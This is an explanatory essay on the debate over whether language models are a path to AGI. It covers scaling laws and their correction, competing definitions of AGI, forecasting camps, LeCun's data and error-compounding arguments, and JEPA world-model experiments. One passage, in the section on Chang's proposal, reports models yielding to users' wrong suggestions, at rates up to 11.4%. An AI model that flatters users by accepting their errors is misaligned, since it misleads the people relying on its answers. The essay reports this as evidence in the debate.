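# Are current AI systems on a path to AGI? The debate, and how calling AI an imperfect tool shapes forecasts and deployment

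## What it means to say that language models are, or are not, a path to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, rather than at a single task such as chess. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks trained first to predict the next piece of a text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. Researchers disagree about whether these models, and the agents that developers build on them, lead to AGI. Some expect more computation and steady engineering to produce AGI within a few years. Others regard the models as useful tools with faults that more computation and engineering of the same kind will not remove.

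Much spending and policy depend on whether language models are a path to AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, puts large technology firms' yearly spending on AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion. It treats this spending as an implicit forecast, though fear of falling behind a rival could explain it equally well. The study also observes that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come. Part of the difficulty is that the meaning of "a path to AGI" varies with what one counts as a language model and as AGI, and with how much new work the path may include.

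### How developers make a language model

Training starts with text, much of it from the public web. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the network's parameters, which are billions of numbers in a large model and start out random. The training program compares the probabilities with the token that came next in the text, then shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable.

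The loss measures how well the model guesses, and a lower loss is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95. Grammar, facts and some ability to reason all help the model guess what comes next in, for example, a chemistry textbook. People disagree about how much reasoning a network learns this way.

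After this stage, a network continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on instructions and good responses. They then use reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. They give the model problems whose answers a program can verify, such as a sum or a piece of code that must pass certain tests, and have it attempt each one many times. Attempts that pass earn a reward, and the training program makes the steps in those attempts more probable. Nobody has to supply a worked solution, so the model can arrive at solutions that were never in its training text. But the method needs a large supply of tasks with trustworthy checks.

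That supply is expensive. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes the work as piecemeal. The first wave of models got its breadth from web data, which was easy to collect. Once the laboratories had used up most of the open web, improving a model in one area of healthcare or finance meant finding or generating data for that area, then cleaning and paraphrasing it. To teach a model to use a web browser, developers build many simulated environments in which it repeatedly practises a narrow set of tasks. Ng points out that a person learns to use a browser with far less practice and can then handle a far wider range of tasks.

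Two further ingredients come after training. The first is a long chain of working that the model can write out before it answers. Each extra token requires another pass through the network, so a longer chain uses more computation on the question, which often improves the answer to a hard problem. The second is the harness, the ordinary software around the model. On its own, a model only produces text. The harness gives it a goal and a list of tools, runs whatever command the model writes, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The model becomes an agent when this loop repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, with some memory for notes.

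"Language models cannot do X" may refer to the next-word predictor alone, to the model after reinforcement learning, or to an agent with tools and notes. Someone who shows that the predictor alone cannot do X still has to show that the agent cannot.

### What the scaling law forecasts

Much of the confidence in scaling, which means improving a model with more computation, data or parameters, comes from formulas that relate loss to size. The best known is from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022). They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, to learn how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using ten times the computation to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues found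 that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, to about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It clearly beat Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same amount of computation.

Their formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

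The constant 1.69 is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text itself is partly unpredictable. The middle term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the last term is the loss added by the finite amount of training. Only these two terms can shrink. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens require a hundred times the computation. The table shows the calculation for Chinchilla, first with the published constants and then with a later correction.

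| | Floor | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published constants, Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Published constants, ten times both | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| Corrected constants, Chinchilla | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Corrected constants, ten times both | 1.82 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

With the published constants, a hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss from about 1.94 to 1.81. The total drop is small, but it halves the removable part of the loss, the part above the floor, from 0.247 to 0.124. Another hundredfold increase would halve it again. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on progress beyond human level, estimates that the computation in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes a little over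 three years.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) made the correction in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged errors instead of summing them, and rounding an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse. The published constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20; the corrected constants give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed the practical advice, so the mistake did little harm to anyone planning a training run, but it matters more for extrapolation. Under the published constants, a hundredfold increase brings the loss to 1.814, which is below 1.817, the floor for models of any size under the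 corrected constants. *Chinchilla scaling*, a summary by Epoch AI, the forecasting group behind the correction, lists some of the group's own earlier work among the results that may need revision.

Both the law and its 20-token rule are now outdated. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule minimises loss for a fixed training budget, whereas developers now often train a small model on far more text than the rule advises because a small model costs less to run afterwards. The formula in *Skaling* (2026) also extrapolates better than Chinchilla's in most of that paper's comparisons. The broad pattern still holds, however, and loss falls smoothly as computation grows.

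Predicting a language model's loss is not enough to predict its abilities. The published formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla, with the lower loss, was more capable, scoring more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. But no one could have used the formula to predict a gain of seven points rather than two or twenty. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and the few tokens that determine whether a difficult proof is correct barely affect it.

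Abilities can also appear suddenly while the underlying skill improves smoothly. Suppose a task has twenty steps and one wrong step ruins it. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 12% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 82%. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Schaeffer and colleagues in which several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly turned out to improve gradually when the researchers scored probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. The jump is still real for people who use the system, because they care about whether it finishes the task.

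The formula also covers only next-word training. It leaves out reinforcement learning, longer computation at answer time and better harnesses, which have produced much of the recent progress. Genewein and colleagues do not settle how ability relates to computation in general. If each equal step in ability needs a multiple of the previous computation, exponential growth in computation yields only steady progress, but if ability grows in proportion to computation, it grows exponentially too. They regard anything between the two as possible, and note cases in which simple scaling laws failed to hold.

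### What would count as AGI

"AGI" is no better defined than "path". OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", and Sarma and colleagues mainly use a looser definition of this kind, under which matching people is enough. Such definitions let people look for AGI's effects, but they leave open which work counts and how much "most" is. Other definitions start from the human mind. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed comparing AI with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains taken from psychometrics, the science of mental testing. GPT-4 scored 27% on their scale and GPT-5 scored 57%, with severe deficits in long-term memory. Still other definitions focus on learning. François Chollet, for example, equates intelligence with the efficiency of acquiring new skills.

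The same system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Imagine a system that does most office work well because its makers spent billions of dollars preparing data and practice environments for one occupation after another. It would pass the economic test but fail the learning test, because a new employee could learn each job in a few weeks. If Ng's account of current methods is right, this example is realistic. The choice of wording also affects forecasts. In one survey of AI researchers, the median dates for "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labor" were 69 years apart.

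Goldfeder (2026) objects to using humans as the yardstick for generality. The tasks used to judge generality are all things humans do, so human generality is built into the test. This applies whether people seem general because they can plan, move about and understand what they see, or because they can train for any profession, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. The objection is a fair criticism of the word "general", but it matters less for forecasts about jobs, which are concerned with the tasks humans do.

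*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) argues that current models already have general intelligence. It starts from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, and requires breadth across domains with real competence in each. It then drops requirements that no individual human meets. Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, summarises the essay as saying that general intelligence need not be perfect or universal, work the way a brain does or exceed human ability. The essay sorts the evidence into tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, and in a March 2025 test judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The expert tier consists of olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary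 discoveries, which few people make and the essay does not require.

The essay answers the usual objections, and *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reproduces several of its answers. Models state falsehoods with confidence, but so do people with false memories. Models need far more data than a child, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. Models act only when a user gives them a task, but the oracle at Delphi also spoke only when consulted.

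Philosophers replied in the comments on the same site. Tim Maudlin raised an old counterexample, an enormous look-up table with a stored answer for every possible input, which could pass any typed test but would have no intelligence. He argued that behaviour is evidence of intelligence only in light of what we know about how it came about. Daniel Story noticed that the essay shifts its standard, starting from what humans can do but later dismissing physical skill as an anthropocentric demand.

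Maudlin's argument shows that outputs alone cannot define intelligence. This matters less for the forecasting dispute, because a look-up table that did everyone's work would displace as many workers as a thinking machine would. But the inner process matters for predicting how a system will behave in situations where nobody has tested it.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Chen and colleagues redefined AGI. They say the term used to mean robust, flexible competence across unfamiliar environments, which a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) cannot establish. They recall a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, even among photographs they had not seen before, without anyone crediting them with abstract thought. They also describe a study in which language models and people rated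 the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people held back while the models gave confident verdicts, even when the uncertainty was flagged in the input.

The news-source study is the strongest part of the reply because it identifies a specific fault that a score would hide. Other parts are dated or prove less than they seem to. The estimate that AI will add at most 0.66% to productivity over ten years depends as much on how the economy responds as on what AI can do. The reply also played down AI's mathematical results as recombinations of known techniques applied to sometimes obscure problems, but Genewein and colleagues, writing later in 2026, could list a proof of finite-time blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch. Even so, a reader who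 thinks AGI must learn on the job and pursue its own goals can accept every fact in Chen and colleagues' essay and still reject its conclusion.

### Four claims about the path

Even people who agree on a definition of AGI may mean different things by "language models are on a path to AGI." The strongest claim is that scale alone is enough, so the same design and training would reach AGI with more computation and data. A weaker claim allows for ordinary improvements to present methods, such as better data, more reinforcement learning, more time to work on each answer, and better harnesses. People who think something is missing also disagree. Some think AGI needs a new idea on top of language models, while others think the models are a detour and researchers will have to start from a different foundation.

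Hardly anyone acts as if scale alone were enough. Genewein and colleagues break recent growth in effective computation into three yearly factors of about 1.5 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from larger investment and 3 from more efficient algorithms. Over five years, the first two would multiply computation by about 740. Including the algorithmic gains raises the effective figure to about 180,000. The estimates are rough, but they show how much of what people call scaling is engineering, mostly many small changes that add up. High-quality text is also finite. Sarma and colleagues cite one estimate that models will use up the public stock between 2026 and 2032, after which growth will depend on synthetic data or on practice in simulated environments.

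The claim about ordinary improvements is therefore the serious optimistic one. The best argument for it is that such improvements have repeatedly been enough for things that were supposed to need a breakthrough. Its weakness is that no clear line separates an ordinary improvement from a breakthrough. One can also believe in incremental work without expecting it to produce AGI soon. Ng expects piecemeal work to keep driving rapid progress, but he rejects the idea that language models will lead to AGI in just a few years.

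*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (Chang, 2026) supports the new-idea claim with a detailed proposal. Chang accepts that a language model is a store of patterns that responds quickly and automatically, but argues that deliberate thought needs a second layer above it. This layer would select the relevant patterns, check whether the reasoning supports the answer, keep a record of commitments and decide when to conclude or refuse. In one of his experiments, two examples that treated the minus sign as plus (7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7) were enough to make every leading model he tested answer 11 to 8 − 3. Chang concludes that the models have the ability but lack the control. He says reasoning training has not supplied that control, since more capable models in OpenAI's GPT-5 line gave in to users' wrong suggestions more often, with the rate reaching 11.4% for GPT-5.1.

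The experiment shows that a little context can redirect a model. It is less clear from the experiment whether the control has to come from a separate layer or could come from more training. Much of what Chang describes would also sit in the harness, where developers already put memory and checks, so people could disagree about whether a success for his design was a new idea or an ordinary improvement.

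The detour claim is the most sweeping. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He argues that models of text lack an internal model of the world. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the claim more bluntly. It lists six problems, including data efficiency, reliability and continual learning (retaining what a model learns from experience after release), and asserts that language models have made no progress on any of them. "No progress" is hard to defend, because one model now does what once took many separate programs. The evaluation group METR also found that the length of software task an agent can complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, reaching nearly five hours by December 2025, and long tasks require some planning and reliability.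 A defender of the post could answer that these gains come from covering more tasks in training, without progress on the underlying problem of generalisation. That argument is stronger, and testing it requires tasks that training cannot have covered.

Language models could also be on a path to AGI indirectly, by helping researchers invent it, even if they never become AGI themselves. Sarma and colleagues report the pessimistic view that current systems may lack the creativity to find their own successors. If they do have that creativity, then work on language models might not delay AGI by much, even if AGI requires a different kind of system.

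### RAND's three camps

Sarma and colleagues group expert opinion differently, by the forecasts it leads to. "Scaling maximalists" expect current architectures, with more computation and with AI's help in research, to yield AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Sarma and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as their example. "Paradigm-shift advocates" think deep learning, the general technique of training large neural networks, can lead to AGI, but only with substantial work beyond scaling. The more hopeful among them imply dates from the mid-2030s to the 2040s, and the more sceptical, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the 2050s or later. "Economic skeptics" doubt that AGI-level ability would quickly change the economy. They may expect the technology soon but the transformation only in the 2040s or later, because reorganising firms, getting regulatory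 approval and building robots all take time.

The maximalist camp includes both the scale-alone claim and the claim about ordinary improvements. The paradigm-shift camp ranges from people who think language models need one additional component to people who would call them a detour. An economic skeptic can hold any of the four claims. So the camps are useful for planning but a rather poor guide to what people believe about the technology.

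An expert who says a new idea is needed and predicts AGI in the 2050s is also guessing at the speed of research, because knowing that an idea is needed doesn't tell us when someone will have it. Sarma and colleagues think the most informative evidence on the technical question will be how models from training runs costing $10 billion or more perform on unfamiliar tasks, since both sides already expect further gains on benchmarks.

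### Calling AI an imperfect tool

In much of the public argument, people skip the four claims and describe AI as a useful but faulty technology. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, for example, call current systems powerful and increasingly useful tools, list their failings and warn against misplaced trust. This imperfect-technology framing usually combines a description (the system makes mistakes), a prediction (it will go on making them) and a prescription (treat it as a tool, with a person in charge).

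Current language models are imperfect tools, and almost nobody disputes this. But observing a fault today doesn't show whether it will persist. The best models' scores on MMLU rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, so "it gets most of the questions wrong" was a correct description in 2020 but a poor guide to what followed. Predicting that a fault will persist requires a reason why it should. The usual reason is that models learn to produce plausible text, whether or not it is true. This is a real argument about next-word training, but it is weaker for a model that has also practised on problems where only correct answers earn a reward. The fault may therefore persist in judging news sources but not in writing code.

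Lasting errors would not rule out AGI either, if Chen and colleagues are right that people count as generally intelligent despite their own errors. In practice, the number of errors matters less than how predictable they are. One commenter at Daily Nous pointed out that a professor can say roughly where her answers may be weak, whereas a model's errors are hard to anticipate.

Calling a system an imperfect tool also does not establish that people should supervise it, since that depends on costs the description leaves out. Suppose a system errs in a share p of cases, an undetected error costs H, and a human check that catches every error costs k. Checking is worthwhile when p × H is greater than k. If the system errs 2% of the time and a check costs $5, it is worth reviewing a contract clause where an error could cost $1,000, but not a product description where an error costs $10. The word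 "tool" can also lead people to supervise too little. David Danks, who co-wrote the Nature essay, warns of systems that affect the world without a human in between, and the habits people have with tools may offer too little protection against those systems.

Sarma and colleagues treated these parts separately when producing their own report. Language models wrote most of its text in late 2025. The researchers found outdated facts and wrong, sometimes non-existent, citations in the drafts, so they checked every reference and kept the substantive decisions for themselves. They accepted the description and followed the prescription, but they did not accept the prediction. They expected later systems to take over much of the drafting, reviewing and fact-checking that they had to steer by hand.

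## Yann LeCun's case that models trained on text cannot reach human level

Yann LeCun argues that language models are a detour, and he supports this view with two calculations. One compares the text a model trains on with what a small child sees, and the other concerns how mistakes accumulate in a long answer. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for about twelve years and left in late 2025 to build an alternative, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

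LeCun's standard is more demanding than the economic definitions of AGI. He wants machines that understand the physical world at least as well as animals do, so a system that did every desk job but could not clear a dinner table would fall short. He dislikes the term "AGI" because, as Columbia Engineering quotes him, "Humans are highly specialized", and he prefers "Advanced Machine Intelligence".

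### The child and the text

The data argument resurfaced in November 2026 in an interview clip, which the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) covered in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). LeCun estimates that nearly all the text publicly available online comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens. At about three bytes a token, that makes 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. LeCun puts the flow through the optic nerves at 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

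The same calculation gave a very different result two years earlier. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) assumed 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each for the model, or 20 terabytes. For the child, he assumed 2 million nerve fibres carrying 10 bytes a second each, or 20 megabytes a second and about 1,150 terabytes in four years. On those figures the child had seen some 50 times more data than the model. On the 2026 figures the child is ahead by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.9. Larger training sets explain part of the change, but most of it comes from a tenfold cut in the estimate for the eye. With the old estimate, the child would still lead by a factor of 13 to 19. If near parity and a fiftyfold gap both lead to "never", the conclusion can't depend on the number of bytes.

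Raw bytes are a poor measure of useful information. A camera pointed at a lawn records every blade of grass many times a second, but almost none of this detail helps anyone predict what will happen next. A physics textbook condenses centuries of observation into very little storage. LeCun's own research starts from this point. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, describes a video model that ignores unpredictable detail, such as the exact location of each blade of grass.

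Another difficulty for LeCun's argument is that people born blind receive none of the 115 terabytes and still reach human intelligence. A defender can answer that they touch things, hear and move about, which a text model does not. That answer seems fair, but it relies on the kind of experience a learner has and no longer needs the calculation about the optic nerve.

A shortage of data does not seem to be the obstacle, since video supplies plenty. LeCun himself noted in 2024 that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every half hour, about as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake. V-JEPA 2 trained on over a million hours, more than sixty times that amount. Cosmos, a video generator from the chip company Nvidia, trained on 20 million hours, or 1,250 times that amount. Neither understands the world as well as a four-year-old does. The hours are not strictly comparable, since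 a child can touch what she sees, but her advantage seems to lie in how much she learns from each hour. That could support a case for new learning methods, but it would be a different argument from LeCun's argument about bytes.

A learner can also produce its own data. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on rivals to language models, reports that DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, without training on existing chess games. It learned by playing against itself. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards likewise gives a language model practice that estimates of the amount of internet text don't include.

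The argument about text alone also applies to fewer and fewer systems. Developers now train the leading chatbots on images as well as text, and some on sound and video. LeCun tends to treat "LLMs" and "text only" as the same thing, as he did at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, according to *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026). He needs a separate objection to models that also learn from video, namely that predicting every token or pixel is the wrong way to learn from it.

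### Do errors compound?

Language models are autoregressive: they generate each token from the tokens before it, including their own. In the 2024 lecture LeCun called such models "doomed" for this reason. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability

P = (1 − e)^n

With e = 1% and n = 1,000, P is about 0.004%, or one chance in 23,000. LeCun added that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign. PPC Land reported that he made the same case at New York University in September 2025.

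Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independence was a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025).

However, whether a model can repair its errors matters more than whether those errors are independent. The probability of a flawless run is the product of each step's probability of being right, given that all earlier steps were right. If each of these probabilities is at most 99%, a run of a thousand steps has at most about a 0.004% chance of being flawless, whether or not the errors are independent. But if the model makes an error on 1% of steps and notices and repairs 99% of those errors, the rate of lasting errors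 falls to 0.01% per step, and a thousand steps succeed with probability 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%.

Miranda suggests a different model of repair, in which a run that has gone off track has a chance r of returning at each later step. A long run is then on track a fraction r/(e + r) of the time, however many steps it takes. The table compares the three cases, with e = 1% throughout and r = 10%.

| Steps | No repair | 99% of errors repaired at once | 10% chance of recovery at each step |
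|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% | 91% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 37% | 91% |

Immediately repairing 99% of errors lets a system complete tasks a hundred times longer, but the errors it misses still ruin a long enough run. The chance of success stops falling with task length only if the system keeps getting chances to recover. Miranda proposes testing which curve fits real systems whose output is checked, for example by software that verifies proofs, but reports no results yet.

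The argument also depends on an ambiguity in the word "error". On a strict reading of LeCun's definition, a token is an error only if no continuation could rescue the answer, so a wrong line of algebra that the model corrects three lines later would not count. Errors in this sense are permanent, but there is no reason to think that they happen anywhere near 1% of the time. The 1% rate is plausible if ordinary slips count as errors, but then it is not plausible that every error is permanent.

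Tokens also differ in how much risk they carry. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, collect studies in which only 5% to 10% of tokens are decisive, such as a factual claim or a logical connective. Grammar and context nearly determine the rest. If 90 tokens in 1,000 are decisive, each with a 1% error rate, and the others are always right, the answer is correct about 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 had that error rate. The decay is still exponential if the number of decisive tokens grows in proportion to length. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that it grows more slowly, but they base this on other people's results and have not measured it on any benchmark.

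Even if a model never corrects its errors, the formula can support optimism, because small gains in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes, which can look like sudden new abilities. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) solves the formula for the task length that a model completes half the time, which is ln 0.5 / ln p for a step accuracy of p. This length is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%.

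LeCun's formula remains a reasonable guide where nobody can notice or undo a mistake. An agent that has sent an email or deleted the only copy of a file cannot backtrack. Errors caused by missing knowledge are also hard to catch. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a method that samples several answers and takes the most common one, which raised a model's score on school mathematics problems by 17.9 points. It works because reasoning mistakes differ from one attempt to the next. But when the model lacks a fact, every attempt tends to fail the same way, so taking the most common answer doesn't help.

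Mistakes can even make later mistakes more likely, because they stay in the text from which the model continues. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches this with a failure rate that is multiplied by 1 + c at each step. If the rate starts at 0.1% and c is 1%, it reaches 0.7% by step 200. The sketch is only qualitative, and the paper does not fit c to data. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) derives exponential decay for one long unbroken run, under idealised assumptions, but finds that splitting the run into segments with fresh starts suppresses the decay. A harness can do this by saving notes and restarting the model with a clean context.

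*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) restates LeCun's argument and recommends systems that use feedback from their surroundings to correct themselves. Agents built on language models already get such feedback through their harness, the software that carries out their actions and returns the results. Their success on the hours-long software tasks in METR's measurements would be very hard to explain if they could not correct their mistakes.

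### What LeCun would build instead

LeCun's alternative centres on a world model, which Brown University (2026) describes as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. A machine can use such a system to compare the predicted results of different actions and choose the best. In his lecture, LeCun gave the example of travelling from his New York office to Paris. A high-level model would plan to reach the airport, and lower-level models would plan the steps to get there, such as going down to the street and finding a taxi.

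The world is only partly predictable, but a model that generates the next frame of a video has to specify every leaf and shadow. The Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) avoids this by predicting an abstract summary of what comes next.

V-JEPA 2 learns in two stages. In the first, software cuts videos into patches and hides some of them. An encoder network turns the visible patches into representations, which are lists of numbers, and a predictor network uses these to estimate the representations of the hidden patches. Training minimises the distance

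|P(Δ, E(x)) − E′(y)|

Here x is the video with patches missing, y is the full video, Δ marks the positions of the gaps, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. E′ is a copy of the encoder whose parameters slowly follow the original's. If the encoder gave every video the same representation, the predictions would be perfect but useless. Using E′ to produce the target, which is fixed at each step and changes only slowly between steps, keeps the network from collapsing in this way.

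In the second stage, the researchers freeze the encoder and train a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video, together with the arm's positions and movements. This predictor learns how a given movement changes the representation of the scene.

The researchers show the system a picture of the result they want. The program encodes the picture, samples 800 possible movements and predicts the representation each would lead to. It keeps the movements whose predicted representations are closest to the goal, samples new ones near them and repeats this ten times. The arm makes the best movement, the camera takes a new picture, and planning starts again. Each movement takes 16 seconds to plan.

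Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitating recorded robot demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
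| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Cosmos, which predicts video frames in detail, needed four minutes to plan each movement. The researchers compared the two systems in only one laboratory, where Cosmos failed every pick-and-place attempt, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 80% of attempts with the cup and 50% with the box. These results are decent evidence for LeCun's claim that abstract prediction suits robots better than generating pixels, though twenty attempts per task is a small sample.

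It is much weaker evidence of a route to human-level intelligence. For pick-and-place, the researchers supplied two intermediate pictures as well as the final one, and the program switched between them on a fixed schedule. They also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. In the comparison with Cosmos, the system planned only one movement ahead. Longer plans are hard partly because the model bases new predictions on its earlier ones, and Assran and colleagues list the resulting "error accumulation" among its limitations. So LeCun's alternative has the same weakness he finds in language models, and it limits the problem as an agent does, by observing the result of each action.

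JEPA may also end up working with language models rather than replacing them. When the researchers connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, the combined system achieved leading results for its size on several video question-answering tests.

LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to pursue the approach, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The same article reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May showed current world models to be brittle. According to Transformer, the company raised the money without any plans to generate revenue. It has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models and a co-author of the V-JEPA 2 paper, described a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products,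 according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article. For now, the published robot experiments are better evidence about the approach than the company's commercial work.

### World models inside language models

At Davos, LeCun said he could not imagine an agentic system working without the ability to predict the consequences of its actions. Many companies were already using agents built on language models, so either these agents can work without predicting consequences, or training on text gives them some ability to do so.

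A 2022 experiment suggests that a model can learn to represent what symbols describe just by predicting the next symbol. As Transformer recounts, researchers trained a small GPT-style model to continue lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs. The training data included neither the rules nor any picture of the board. The researchers then examined the model's internal activity and found a representation of the board, which the model used to choose its moves.

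A later experiment with New York driving directions was less encouraging. Researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on turn-by-turn routes until the models predicted the next turn almost perfectly. High accuracy on familiar routes hid the flaws in the models' implicit map of the city, which was full of nonsensical routes and physically impossible connections. A driver with such a map would do well on ordinary journeys but could get lost when a closed street forced a detour.

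The two results are compatible. Othello has 64 squares and a few exact rules, so a faithful model of the board is a compact way to predict legal moves. A city is much larger and less regular, and a model can predict most routes using local patterns rather than an accurate map. Neither experiment tested a model as large as today's or one trained with reinforcement learning, so they show that both outcomes are possible but not how good the world models in current systems are.

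Balestriero and LeCun (2026) offer newer evidence in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, which measures how similarly text and image models organise the world. They take 1,024 pictures, each paired with a text. For each pair, they use an image model to find the ten most similar pictures and a text model to find the ten most similar texts. The score is the share of the two lists that overlaps, which would be about 0.01 by chance. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, scores 0.154, while a JEPA with only 109 million parameters, trained on text alone, scores 0.184.

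The small model, a JEPA, learns to give two descriptions of the same scene similar representations, rather than to continue a document. On the same collection of texts, this method needed 1/42 as many training samples as next-token prediction to reach the same score. Balestriero and LeCun conclude that next-token prediction is a very inefficient way to learn such representations. But their result also weakens the data argument, since the better model was trained on far less text and no images. Text apparently contains more information about the visible world than language models extract from it.

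One reservation is that the pairs bring in outside information, because someone or something must know which two texts describe the same picture. *Platonic Reasoning* (2026) partly removes this reservation by searching for suitable pairs automatically. Its 109-million-parameter JEPA, trained on Wikipedia, scores higher than every language model tested, the largest of which has 284 billion parameters. However, the search rates ways of forming pairs by the alignment they produce.

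Balestriero and LeCun also offer a proof that, under idealised conditions, JEPAs trained on different media learn the same representation up to a rotation. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objects that the proof assumes a unique solution. If both members of every pair show exactly the same state of the world, any suitably normalised representation satisfies the training objective, so two models need not learn the same one. With 60 possible states and 8 dimensions, Li finds a 436-dimensional family of solutions, and rotations account for only 28 of those dimensions. Li still accepts the experiments as evidence that better pairs give better alignment. But LeCun's definition of a world model requires prediction, and a model can group pictures of falling cups together without being able to predict that a cup will fall.

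### LeCun's record as a forecaster

On a slide in March 2024, LeCun listed things that autoregressive language models were "not good for", including reasoning, planning, mathematics, using tools such as search engines and calculators, taking account of recent information, and giving factual and consistent answers. He presented these as current faults, but on other slides he attributed such failings to the models' design and said that the models could not approach human-level intelligence.

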